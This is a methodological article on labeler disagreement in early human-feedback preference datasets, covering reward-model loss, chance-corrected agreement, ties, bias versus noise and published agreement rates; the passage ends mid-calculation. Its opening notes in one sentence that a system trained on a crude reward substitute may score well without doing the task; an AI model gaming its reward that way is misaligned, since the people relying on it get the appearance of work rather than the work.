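# Labeler disagreement and noise in early human-feedback datasets

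## How preference labels are collected and what an agreement rate measures

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, and a designer must specify in advance what earns that reward. No formula captures what makes a summary good or an answer helpful, and a system trained on a crude substitute may learn to score well without doing the task, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). But people can often tell which of two attempts is better even when they can't state the rule. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the modern method to two groups that in 2011 independently proposed learning from such preferences instead of numerical rewards.

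RLHF is best known for its use on large language models, which generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next. A model trained only on a mass of human writing tends to reproduce the patterns in that writing, including the harmful ones. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls RLHF the dominant technique for bringing a model's behavior closer to what people want, though similar methods that use the same kind of human judgments are gaining ground. OpenAI and Anthropic first applied RLHF to language models at scale between 2020 and 2022. Their labelers disagreed with one another, or with the researchers who employed them, on roughly a quarter to a little over a third of the cases.

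### From a choice to a trained model

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) set the pattern for collecting preference labels at OpenAI in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They started with a language model that could already write passable summaries of Reddit posts, and collected several summaries of the same post. A labeler, a person paid to judge outputs (other projects say contractor, crowdworker or annotator), then read two of them and recorded which was better. Each such judgment is called a comparison.

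The researchers used the comparisons to train a reward model, a second language model with its last layer replaced so that it takes in a post and a summary and outputs a single number. They then used reinforcement learning to train the summarizing model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. They subtracted a penalty from the score as the model drifted from its starting point, partly because the reward model's scores are unreliable for text unlike anything the labelers saw. A team can sample from the improved model, collect more comparisons and repeat the process.

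Other projects used the same basic procedure but changed the judging task. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), a forerunner of this work, labelers saw four outputs at once and picked the best, which gave more information for each prompt they read. In *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), labelers compared two long answers to a question, each with references from the web. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes the general instruction-following model InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine outputs, so each ranking contained between six and 36 pairs. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), labelers chatted with the model, saw two possible replies at each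 turn and picked one to continue with.

Ziegler and colleagues used comparisons after trying ratings from 1 to 10 in an earlier version. Two good labelers would often use the rating scale differently, and their scores drifted as the model changed and they got used to its new level. Choosing between outputs avoids most of these problems but doesn't record how much better the chosen output was.

### The pairwise loss

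Training a reward model means adjusting it to make a certain quantity, the loss, as small as possible. For a prompt x, an output a that the labeler chose and an output b that the labeler rejected, the loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ converts the difference between two scores into a probability. Ouyang and colleagues describe the score difference as the log-odds that a labeler will prefer the first output, a, to the second, b. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that the labeler prefers a divided by the probability that the labeler prefers b. If the scores are equal, the predicted probability that the labeler prefers a is 50%. It rises to 73% if a scores one point higher than b, and to 88% if a scores two points higher.

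Suppose the reward model scores one output two points higher than the other. The loss is about 0.13 if the labeler chose the higher-scored output and about 2.1 if the labeler chose the other, so training changes the model most when it confidently predicts the wrong choice. For a choice among four outputs, Ziegler and colleagues raised e to the power of each score and divided the chosen output's result by the total to get its predicted probability. With two options, this becomes the formula above.

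The formula uses scores to predict which response labelers will pick, not to measure quality directly. Where labelers split on similar pairs, training moves the scores closer together. Only the differences between scores affect these predictions, so adding ten to every score changes none of them. Stiennon and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point by convention, at the average score of the summaries that Reddit users had written.

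### Who agrees with whom

An agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same output. Measuring it requires more than one person to label the same comparison. Early projects did this sparingly because a second label costs as much as labeling a new comparison. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their queries to five labelers each, and two authors then labeled 100 of those. With a sample that size, any agreement rate that involves an author has a margin of around five percentage points.

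The two people may both be researchers on the project. They know what they want from the model and are motivated to choose carefully, so if they disagree, carelessness and misread instructions are unlikely causes. The options may be so close in quality that the same person might choose either on another day, or the two researchers may weigh accuracy against coverage differently. Ziegler and colleagues expected this sort of disagreement even between people who understood the task the same way, because much of their data compared similar outputs from a single model. The researcher–researcher rate is also a benchmark for labelers, since it would be odd to fault them for disagreeing with a researcher no more often than another researcher does.

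Agreement between researchers and labelers shows whether the labelers have learned the researchers' standard. It measures accuracy only if that standard is the target. That was the case for Stiennon and colleagues, who defined a good summary by their own judgment and hired labelers because they had no time to make all the comparisons themselves. Coyne calls this arrangement "extension" because the labelers extend the designers' views to new cases. Under it, a designer may overrule a labeler and treat disagreement as noise. Anthropic's team mostly let labelers apply their own sense of what is helpful or harmful, so it is much harder to call a labeler's disagreement with a researcher an error.

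The labeler–labeler rate measures consistency, not correctness. Ziegler and colleagues found that their labelers liked summaries made of whole sentences lifted from the source, and suspected that some of them were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Two labelers who both do this will agree often, even though the researchers never intended them to judge summaries this way. It therefore helps to compare the labeler–labeler rate with the labeler–researcher rate. If labelers agree with each other clearly more than they agree with researchers, they probably share a standard of their own. Coyne argues that when labelers are supposed to represent a varied public, there is no particular reason to expect high agreement, and a low rate doesn't count against the data.

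### Correcting for chance

Some agreement comes from luck, and how much depends on the task. Artstein gives an extreme case, in which annotators search a text of some 19,000 words and symbols for the roughly 200 that describe the renaming of a gene. Two annotators who marked entirely different sets of 200 would still agree about 98% of the text, without having found one item in common. The usual remedy is a coefficient of the family to which Cohen's kappa belongs. All of them rescale the raw rate so that chance scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1:

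corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

In the gene example, two people who each marked 1% of the text at random would agree on about 98% of it, so the agreement rate corrected for chance is about zero.

Chance agreement is easier to work out for preference comparisons. The outputs are distinguished only by their position on the screen, so a person who guesses should pick each one equally often. A guesser therefore matches another person's choice half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. This means the raw rates from 2019 and from the later projects are not directly comparable.

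According to the appendix of Ziegler et al., pairs of labelers picked the same Reddit summary out of four 46% of the time, though the main text gives that number as the agreement between authors and labelers. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their labelers on about 63% of choices between two replies. The second rate is higher, but the two aren't directly comparable, because choosing at random would produce 25% agreement with four options and 50% with two.

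| | Observed | Chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four summaries, 2019 | 46% | 25% | (0.46 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.28 |
| Better of two replies, 2022 | 63% | 50% | (0.63 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.26 |

After correction, only a small difference remains, and it is within the margin of error of the 2019 figure. Two people would score 0.28 if they both knew the answer on 28% of comparisons and guessed independently on the rest. They would agree on that 28% plus a quarter of the other 72%, or 46% in total. This is a simplification, since real comparisons range from obvious to nearly impossible to judge, but it shows how little agreement beyond chance a raw rate of 46% or 63% implies.

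The correction only removes the advantage of guessing among fewer options. It doesn't account for how close the outputs are in quality, or for whose choices are being compared (one row of the table compares labelers with each other, and the other compares researchers with labelers). When people choose the best of four outputs, two people who rank all four identically except for swapping the top two also count as disagreeing.

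### What to do with ties

Labelers often think that two outputs are equally good, and scoring methods for these cases differed. Stiennon and colleagues computed agreement only on comparisons where both people had a preference. Nakano and colleagues included the other comparisons too, and counted it as 50% agreement when one person chose "equally good" and the other had a preference.

The rule for counting neutral labels can change an agreement rate by several points. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs of labels, 20 pairs have one neutral label and the other 80 have two stated preferences, which agree 79% of the time. Excluding the pairs with a neutral label gives an agreement rate of 79%. Counting each of them as half an agreement adds 10 to the 63.2 agreements from the other pairs, for a rate of about 73%. The chance-corrected figures are 0.58 and 0.46.

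An agreement rate can depend heavily on how ties are counted. *RRHF* (2023), which presents a later training method, reports that pairs of reviewers gave the same label on 57.7% of comparisons and did not contradict each other on 84.4%. The difference of 26.7 points presumably consists of comparisons that only one reviewer called a tie. Giving those half credit would produce a rate of 71%. Excluding every comparison with a tie would produce at most 79%, and less if both reviewers sometimes called a tie. The reviewers had only 30 comparisons in common, so the exact values deserve little weight.

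Projects also differed in whether they trained on ties. Nakano and colleagues included them as 50% labels, so the reward model learned to score the two answers alike. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged labelers to mark ties but dropped them from reward-model training, while Anthropic's team discarded any comparison on which the labeler expressed only the weakest available preference. In the 2019 project, labelers could not mark ties and had to pick one output out of four. Their choices between nearly equal outputs were more or less arbitrary, which must have lowered agreement. Part of any later improvement in agreement could come simply from letting labelers say they had no preference.

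### What more labels could fix

When two labelers disagree, the natural remedy is to ask more people and take the majority label. Stiennon and colleagues inferred from their labelers' disagreement that combining several people's labels on each comparison would make the data more reliable, but they usually collected only one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. A year earlier, Ziegler and colleagues had put "noise" in quotation marks and doubted that averaging would resolve all the practical difficulties of an ambiguous task.

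Some disagreements between labelers may be mistakes, while others may reflect different ideas of what "better" means. Averaging enough votes cancels out random mistakes, but it doesn't correct a shortcut that most labelers share. When labelers judge by different standards, a majority vote picks a winner without showing that the minority was wrong. A single agreement rate is compatible with any mixture of these, so we need to ask what averaging more labels would have fixed in each early dataset.

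## What random error, shared bias and differing standards each predict

Stiennon and colleagues reproduce a Reddit post in which a 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first ever date. He had a girlfriend for three years, but they never went on dates. He met someone new at a festival a few days ago, and tomorrow they will cycle to the beach. Suppose two labelers compare two summaries of this post and choose different ones. Their disagreement could have four distinct explanations.

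One labeler may have made a random error. The man's own summary opens with "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which suggests that he is returning to dating. A careful reader notices this and a tired one misses it, and on another day they might swap roles. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) lists momentary inattention and fatigue as causes of random error. Such errors make labels vary without consistently pushing them in one direction, according to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026).

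Labelers may also disagree because the two summaries are about equally good. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) includes a pair from the 2020 data on which 22 labelers split 11 to 11. In both summaries, the question was whether to spend a road trip revisiting childhood places or seeing new ones, and one also included a request for the best route. On another pair from the same data, all 22 labelers chose the same summary. Gooding and Mansoor argue that the gap in quality between the two options strongly influences how often people agree.

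Shared bias, by contrast, leads labelers to make the same mistake. Suppose one summary copies the man's sentence about the festival word for word, while the other paraphrases his request for tips. The paraphrase is better because it tells the reader what he wants. But if most labelers take the shortcut that Ziegler and colleagues suspected, most of them will choose the copied sentence.

The last explanation is differing standards. One model's summary described a date with a girl the poster had met a few days earlier, followed by two short questions. Another model's summary mentioned that it was his first date, that they would cycle there and that he was nervous, and ended with "Thanks!" Labelers who value brevity could consistently choose the first summary, and those who value the tone of the original could consistently choose the second. Stiennon and colleagues' instructions allowed either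 choice. The researchers listed six qualities, from capturing the essence of the post down to matching its style, and gave more weight to those near the top, but told labelers that there were no "hard and fast rules" for trading one against another.

Writers on annotation often use only two categories, random and systematic. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* counts both ambiguous rules and annotators' stable biases as systematic. The systematic category is too coarse here because it includes both biases that everyone shares, which produce agreement, and stable differences between people, which produce disagreement. Writers also commonly distinguish noise from signal. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) reserves "signal" for disagreement that occurs because people must draw on their own beliefs and experiences to do the task, and recommends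 fixing the rest by correcting mistakes or clarifying instructions.

We can rarely tell from a single comparison why labelers disagreed. The 11–11 split looks like a near-tie in quality, but the summary with the extra question is also longer and covers more, so eleven labelers who prize brevity and eleven who prize coverage would produce the same count. We need patterns over many comparisons to tell the explanations apart.

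### What averaging removes

Suppose that each labeler gives a score for how much better summary A is than summary B, with a negative score if B is better. Let d be the true difference and b the bias that the labelers share on this comparison. Each labeler also makes a random error, which is zero on average and has variance s². A labeler's score is then d + b + the random error. The average of n independent scores misses d by b plus the average of n random errors. Independent errors partly cancel, so the variance of their average is s²/n, and

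expected squared error of the average = b² + s²/n

With a single labeler, mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared, an equation the psychologist Daniel Kahneman explains in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. Extra labels reduce only the noise.

Suppose A is truly better by 1 point, a shared bias moves everyone 2 points toward B, and the random errors have a standard deviation of 3 points. The expected squared error of the average is 4 + 9 = 13 with one labeler, 4 + 1 = 5 with nine, and 4.01 with 900. As labelers are added, the average approaches −1, which favors B by 1 point. The average of 900 labelers will therefore pick the wrong summary almost every time, and it will look far more certain than one labeler's score.

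Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 implies that if each labeler independently picks the better summary more than half the time, the majority of a large enough group will almost always pick it too. If each labeler picks it less than half the time, the majority of a large group will almost always be wrong, so collecting more labels does not correct a bias the labelers share.

Both results depend on independent errors, and *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) warns that this assumption often fails. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labelers a chat room where they could discuss difficult comparisons. This is a sensible way to teach a standard, but it means that three labels may contain less information than three independent ones would. Carelessness can also bias ratings in one direction. In a dataset of harm ratings that Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) analyzed in *Position*,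 the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. An error that many people make in the same direction belongs in b, whatever caused it, and averaging does not remove it.

The equation also assumes that a true difference d exists. When labelers have differing standards, there may be no true difference until someone chooses a standard. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* describes an alternative model in which every label is a valid judgment and the spread of labels is the spread of opinion in the population. Kahneman defines noise as *unwanted* variability, which is a problem for an organization trying to speak with one voice, but he says that nobody would want all film reviewers to be identical. If the labelers' job is to extend the researchers' judgment, d is the researchers' considered verdict. If their job is to give their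 own opinions, the average estimates the balance of opinion among them, and more labels make that estimate more precise but not more correct.

### One agreement rate, two datasets

Stiennon and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. At least two very different imaginary datasets would give that number.

In the uniform dataset, every comparison has a better summary, and each labeler independently picks it with probability 0.83. Two labelers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

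0.83² + 0.17² = 0.69 + 0.03 = 0.72

In the split dataset, all labelers make the same choice on 44% of comparisons and divide evenly on the other 56%. Two labelers always agree on the 44% and agree half the time on the rest:

0.44 + 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.72

Suppose three labelers vote on each comparison, and someone checks the result against an outside judge. The judge is a person of the same kind and skill as the labelers but did not vote.

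In the uniform dataset, the majority is right if all three labelers are right or exactly two are, which has probability 0.83³ + 3 × 0.83² × 0.17 = 0.92. The outside judge is still right only 83% of the time. The two agree if both are right or both are wrong:

0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 ≈ 0.78

Voting raised agreement from 72% to 78%. Even infinitely many voters could only raise it to 83%, because the judge's own mistakes would remain.

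In the split dataset, everyone agrees on 44% of comparisons, so the vote changes nothing there. On the other 56%, the majority is equally likely to favor either option, so the judge matches it half the time. Agreement stays at 0.44 + 0.28 = 0.72, even with 300 voters.

The size of the gain from voting is therefore evidence about what kind of disagreement a dataset contains. When Stiennon and colleagues took a vote of three on part of their data, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. But measuring the gain reliably requires a lot of data. With 100 comparisons, each agreement rate has a standard error of about 4.5 points, nearly as large as the six-point difference between the two imaginary datasets. A careless judge would also hide much of the gain.

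When labelers split evenly on a comparison, each may be choosing at random, or half may firmly prefer one summary and half the other. Voting can't distinguish these cases, and it can't reveal a bias that the labelers share with the judge.

### Comparing two groups of judges

To find a bias that labelers share but researchers don't, it helps to compare how often people disagree between the two groups and within each group. Frequent disagreement between the groups isn't enough evidence by itself, because labelers who make many random errors will often disagree with researchers even if both groups have the same standard.

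For each comparison, let u be the labelers' leaning: the share of labelers who would choose summary A minus the share who would choose B. It runs from −1 to 1. If 80% would choose A, then u is 0.6. Let v be the researchers' leaning, defined in the same way. Two labelers who judge independently agree with probability (1 + u²)/2, which for an 80–20 split is 0.68. A labeler and a researcher agree with probability (1 + uv)/2. Correcting for chance leaves simple expressions:

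- corrected agreement among labelers = average of u²
- corrected agreement among researchers = average of v²
- corrected agreement between the groups = average of u × v

If the two groups lean identically on every comparison, all three averages are equal. If researchers are steadier than labelers, so that v is always the same positive multiple of u, the agreement between the groups equals the geometric mean of the agreement within them, meaning the square root of their product. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it can never exceed that:

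average of uv ≤ √(average of u² × average of v²)

Dividing the left side by the right gives the attenuation-corrected agreement, which is 1 if the two groups lean the same way in a constant proportion and falls as their leanings diverge. If labelers agree with each other 72% of the time and researchers agree with each other 80% of the time, the chance-corrected figures are 0.44 and 0.60. Their geometric mean is 0.51, which corresponds to a raw agreement rate of about 76% between labelers and researchers. Labelers who share the researchers' standard could therefore agree with researchers more often than with one another, because the researchers make fewer random errors.

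Suppose a shared bias in the uniform dataset leads each labeler to pick the wrong summary with probability 0.83 on a fifth of comparisons. Labelers still agree with each other 72% of the time. An equally skilled researcher without the bias agrees with them on 72% of the other comparisons but only 28% of the biased ones, or 63% overall. Corrected for chance, agreement is 0.26 between the groups and 0.44 within each, a ratio of 0.60. Taking the majority vote of three labelers raises agreement with the researcher from 63% to only 67%.

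The ratio adapts the correction for attenuation that Charles Spearman published in 1904. Imprecise measurement of two traits makes the correlation between them look weaker than it is, so Spearman divided the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. In *Cross-replication Reliability*, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) replaced the correlation with a version of Cohen's kappa computed between two groups of annotators, and replaced the reliabilities with the kappa within each group. They tried it on four million judgments of facial expressions in videos, which annotators in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur made separately.

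Two emotions show why the division matters. For "awe", the kappa between annotators in Mexico City and Budapest was only 0.08, but the kappa within each city was just 0.12, giving a ratio of 0.69. Most of the apparent disagreement between the cities was therefore already present within each one. For "contentment", the kappas were 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur, but essentially zero between them. Anyone who checked only the agreement within each city would have thought that all the annotators understood the task in the same way.

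The method assumes that both groups judge the same comparisons, since otherwise one group might have had harder ones. It also assumes that people judge independently, and it requires at least two people in each group to label each comparison. The inequality holds for true averages, so estimates from a small sample can exceed 1. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, advises reporting such values as 1.0, and relays warnings that the correction doesn't improve the underlying measurements and doesn't suit hypothesis tests. The correction can still help tell whether an association is low because the measurements are imprecise or because the two sets are really unrelated.

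### Asking the same person again

If labelers split evenly on a comparison, the obvious next step is to ask each of them again later. Labelers who apply different standards will repeat their choices, while those who made a mistake or had no preference will often change theirs. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) recommends measuring this self-agreement alongside agreement between labelers.

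Self-agreement also helps give a rough estimate of how much disagreement comes from stable differences between people and how much from instability within each person. If repeat judgments are independent, corrected self-agreement minus corrected agreement between people equals the variance of individual leanings, averaged over comparisons. Suppose two labelers agree 72% of the time and the same labeler agrees with an earlier choice 80% of the time. The corrected figures are 0.44 and 0.60. Agreement between labelers is therefore 0.56 short of perfect, with 0.16 due to stable differences and 0.40 to instability. If self-agreement were also 72%, there would be no sign of differing standards.

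The table shows what the pure form of each explanation predicts for a dataset in which two labelers agree 72% of the time. The bias row uses the example above, with random errors throughout and a shared bias on a fifth of comparisons.

| | Same labeler asked again | Vote of three, against another labeler | Vote of three, against a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | 72% | 78% | 78% |
| Near-ties | 72% | 72% | 72% |
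| Differing standards | 100% | 72% | 72% |
| Shared bias with random error | 72% | 78% | 67% |

Memory complicates the repeat test. A labeler who recalls an earlier answer may repeat it without judging again, which makes self-agreement look too high. *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad* describes a general knowledge quiz that people took twice. Averaging each person's two answers reduced the error, and it helped more when the answers were three weeks apart, presumably because people had forgotten what they first wrote.

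A labeler who always picks the output on the left will seem perfectly consistent if a repeated pair keeps its order and perfectly inconsistent if the order is reversed. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which asked people how similar two responses were, repeated pairs after a long delay and in reversed order. Each person's ratings were stable, but people agreed with each other only moderately. The study also included pairs of identical responses to catch inattentive raters. A preference project could do the same with pairs that have an obvious winner.

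Low self-agreement alone doesn't show whether a labeler made random errors or found the two responses nearly tied. Inattention should cause reversals on easy comparisons as well as hard ones, while near-ties should cause them mainly where the labeler felt little preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who judged the same pairs again after three days reversed slight preferences more often than strong ones, as expected with near-ties.

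An unstable answer sometimes means the person had no preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Averaging many such answers would give a precise number that described nobody's opinion. The researchers accept that averaging works when annotators understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views and use an interface that records those views accurately. They think many comparisons with a clear difference in quality meet these conditions.

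Labelers who each answer consistently can still disagree with one another, either because they read the instruction differently or because they value different things. For example, one may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, asking them again can't distinguish these two explanations. Clearer instructions could settle a difference in reading, but they would only override a difference in values. To find out which it is, researchers have to ask labelers how they understood the criterion or study how their answers vary across many items. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) does the latter, using a statistical model that separates item difficulty from stable personal tendencies and random fluctuation.

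### Whether the common leaning is right

Kahneman recommends that organizations run a "noise audit", in which interchangeable employees judge the same case separately. Executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters' judgments to vary by about 10%, but the figure was closer to 55%. Measuring this variation didn't require knowing the correct answer. The tests above don't require it either, so none of them can show whether the answer that people lean toward is correct.

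If labelers and researchers both overrate confident prose, the attenuation-corrected agreement between them can still be 1. If the two groups differ systematically, the corrected agreement falls by the same amount whichever group is mistaken. Consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate either. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected* (Fiechter and Kornell, 2021), people estimated the number of asterisks on a screen. After practice with feedback, they gave almost the same answer each time, so averaging one person's answers no longer helped. Averaging across people still did, because each person had kept an error of their own that repetition couldn't reveal.

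Evidence from outside the labels is needed. A claim about the beach trip is easy to check against the post, but no such check exists for a choice between a short summary and a fuller one. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that weighing length against coverage "involve[s] an arbitrary decision".

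## The agreement rates reported from 2019 to 2022

For its 2019 and 2020 projects, OpenAI published how often labelers agreed with each other, how often researchers agreed with each other, and how often labelers agreed with researchers. All three rates are needed to compare the two groups, but the reports on OpenAI's two later projects and on Anthropic's give only one or two of them. When people chose between two outputs, most of the overall rates were within a few percentage points of 73%, and the main exception was Anthropic's 63%. Similar rates don't necessarily mean similar data, because the projects used different kinds of text, sampling methods and rules for ties.

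### The 2019 baseline

Ziegler and colleagues trained models on four tasks and measured agreement on two. In the sentiment task, labelers read a short passage from a book and picked the "most positive and happy" of four continuations, each about a sentence long. In the summarization task, they read a Reddit post and picked the best of four summaries. Two authors also labeled 100 queries from each task, and all four options in those queries came from a single model that had not yet been trained on human feedback.

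On sentiment, two labelers made the same choice 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. An author and a labeler agreed 44% of the time, and the two authors agreed 62% of the time. The options were often hard to tell apart, which helps explain the low rates on a question that sounds easy. In one published example, Pearl and her companions walk up to the counter of a police station. In one continuation she introduces herself and her friend Mike, in another someone asks to speak to an officer, and a third begins with an offer of help. None of these is clearly the happiest, and labelers could not mark a tie.

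On Reddit summaries, two labelers agreed 46% of the time, an author and a labeler 38%, and the two authors 61%. The authors checked 30 of the untrained model's summaries and found only six that made no unsupported statements. If each of the four summaries in a query independently had a one-in-five chance of being accurate, about 41% of queries would have no accurate summary, and another 41% would have exactly one.

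Someone choosing among four flawed summaries has to decide which flaw matters most. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that this made consistent labeling difficult even for honest labelers, including themselves. They suggested asking people to describe a problem with a summary instead. Two people who disagree about which problem is worst might still agree that both problems are real.

These rates come from a table in the paper's appendix, which lists 38% on sentiment and 46% on summaries as agreement between labelers. The main text describes both figures as agreement between authors and labelers. The margins of error suggest that the appendix is right. Five labels per query make ten pairs of labelers, so the rate between labelers should be the most precise of the three. In the appendix, the 38% and 46% have margins of two points, while every rate involving an author has a margin of five.

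### Pairs of summaries in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues showed labelers two summaries of a Reddit post and asked how confident they were, on a nine-point scale, that one was better. The researchers calculated agreement using only which summary each labeler preferred, and left out ties.

The best-known figures in "Learning to summarize from human feedback" come from comparisons between two summaries by the same 1.3-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned only on summaries written by Reddit users. The researchers used this subset because they had labeled more of it than any other. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, with a standard error of two points, while the researchers, who had defined the task, agreed with each other 73% of the time, with a standard error of four. The researchers attributed much of the noise to comparisons being "quite difficult and subjective".

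The researchers estimated that labelers agreed with them 73% of the time, plus or minus three points, across the whole training dataset, weighting each labeler by the amount of work they did. Labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. On the comparisons used in the main evaluation of the finished models, both rates were 73%.

Within these averages, labelers' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries sampled from a model already trained on feedback, with enough randomness to make them differ. The easiest were between a summary by an earlier model and one written by the Reddit user.

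Agreement between researchers also varied with difficulty, from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest. It reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed with each other. The researchers could therefore settle most of their differences by talking, perhaps because one had noticed something the other had missed, or because one persuaded the other. But judgments made after discussion were no longer independent, so the 95% doesn't measure how reliable a single researcher is.

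One hard comparison was between two summaries of a post about wedding planning. The writer is anxious about shopping for a dress without her mother and worries that she will cry and offend her future mother-in-law. She is also having trouble with her bridal party. One summary mentioned both problems but wrongly said she was having doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and causing offense. Four labelers chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one. The researchers picked this example from ten close votes because it clearly showed the trade-off between coverage and accuracy, so it isn't typical.

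### How the choice of pairs moves the rate

The overall rate depends heavily on which summaries a project decides to compare. Stiennon and colleagues also published agreement between labelers for four sets of comparisons in which both summaries came from the same model. Three of the four rates are clearly below the 72% for the whole dataset, though two of those have wide margins:

- 68.6 ± 1.7% for the 1.3-billion-parameter model described above
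- 70.8 ± 2.6% for a larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, trained in the same way
- 60.4 ± 5.9% for a model of that larger size after training on human feedback
- 66.9 ± 4.3% for a model that summarized news articles

The 60.4% agreement rate is only about ten points better than guessing. It comes from few repeated labels, but we would expect a rate this low if training makes a model's outputs more alike in quality. If so, a project that keeps collecting labels on its newest model could see agreement fall even if its labelers are as careful as before.

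By the counts the researchers published for their final reward models, about 44% of comparisons in the full training dataset were between the Reddit user's own summary and a model's. About 41% were between two summaries from the same model, and the rest were between summaries from different models. The same labelers would probably have agreed less often if the researchers had collected fewer comparisons of the first kind and more of the other two.

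Agreement was much higher when one summary was a deliberate improvement on the other. The researchers had labelers edit summaries to make them better, then asked different labelers to choose between the two versions without knowing which was edited. Excluding uncertain answers, the second group chose the edited version about 86% of the time. The figure was 89% when the edit made the summary longer and 76% when it made it shorter. Some labelers who preferred the longer original may have missed the point of the edit, and others may have valued coverage more than brevity.

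### Answers, instructions and conversations

In Nakano and colleagues' project, labelers took about ten minutes to compare two answers with web references. They could mark individual claims as supported or unsupported before giving a final verdict, and they did not have to research the facts themselves. The researchers completed about 100 comparisons and gave the same ones to all the labelers. They reported that labelers agreed with researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time.

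The two rates are effectively equal, since a one-point difference is not meaningful with only 100 comparisons. Half credit for ties also makes them slightly low compared with the 2020 rates. If one pair of labels in ten received half credit, a rate of 73% would correspond to about 76% among the rest. Agreement on a shared set may also differ from agreement in the training data. Five of the 56 contractors supplied about half of all the data, so if they were more or less consistent than the others, the training labels would differ in consistency from the labels in the shared set.

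In the InstructGPT project, about 40 contractors ranked several responses to each request, with tasks as varied as writing stories and extracting names from an article. They agreed 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points, while labelers who supplied no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. The project's researchers considered this agreement high for such a complex task, and compared it with the 73% agreement between researchers who judged summaries in 2020. But the 2020 researchers chose between two summaries by a single model, while a ranking of several responses also includes pairs from opposite ends of the list, which should be easier to judge than two neighbors.

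Anthropic's researchers relabeled about 320 comparisons and agreed with their labelers on about 63% of them. They called this poor compared with the rates from OpenAI's summarization and InstructGPT projects. With 320 comparisons, the standard error is about 2.7 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a ten-point gap. However, the researchers suspected that the sample was unusually hard, because their reward model was several percentage points less accurate at predicting the labelers' choices on it than on the full test set.

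Anthropic's labelers also knew what they wanted from the model, because they were choosing how to continue conversations they had started themselves. A researcher who read the conversation later had to infer what the labeler had wanted. This could lower agreement even if both people had the same idea of a helpful reply.

### The rates side by side

The table gives each raw rate, followed in parentheses by the rate corrected for chance. Chance agreement is 25% for the two 2019 rows and 50% for the others. Margins are one standard error. The 2019 rates come from the paper's appendix.

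| | Two labelers | Researcher and labeler | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 2019 | 38 ± 2% (0.17) | 44 ± 5% (0.25) | 62 ± 5% (0.49) |
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | 46 ± 2% (0.28) | 38 ± 5% (0.17) | 61 ± 5% (0.48) |
| Reddit summaries by one model, 2020 | 68.6 ± 1.7% (0.37) | 77 ± 2% (0.54) | 73 ± 4% (0.46) |
| Full training dataset, 2020 | 72% (0.44) | 73 ± 3% (0.46) | – |
| Main evaluation, 2020 | 73 ± 2% (0.46) | 73 ± 3% (0.46) | – |
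| Answers with web references, 2021 | 73% (0.46) | 74% (0.48) | – |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 72.6 ± 1.5% (0.45) | – | – |
| Anthropic conversations, 2022 | – | about 63% (0.26) | – |

Even after correction, the 2019 figures probably understate how often the same people would have agreed when comparing two summaries at a time. Two people who differ only in the order of their top two summaries count as disagreeing, though they would agree on five of the six possible pairs.

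### Did labelers and researchers lean the same way?

Where all three rates exist, they can be used to calculate the attenuation-corrected agreement, which is near 1 if labelers and researchers lean the same way. The method also works with four options. A group's leaning on a query then consists of four shares, one for each option, and the probability that two people agree is the sum of the products of their groups' shares for each option. The corrected agreement still cannot exceed 1 if chance agreement is set at 25%.

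For the 2019 sentiment task, the calculation is

0.253 / √(0.173 × 0.493) = 0.87

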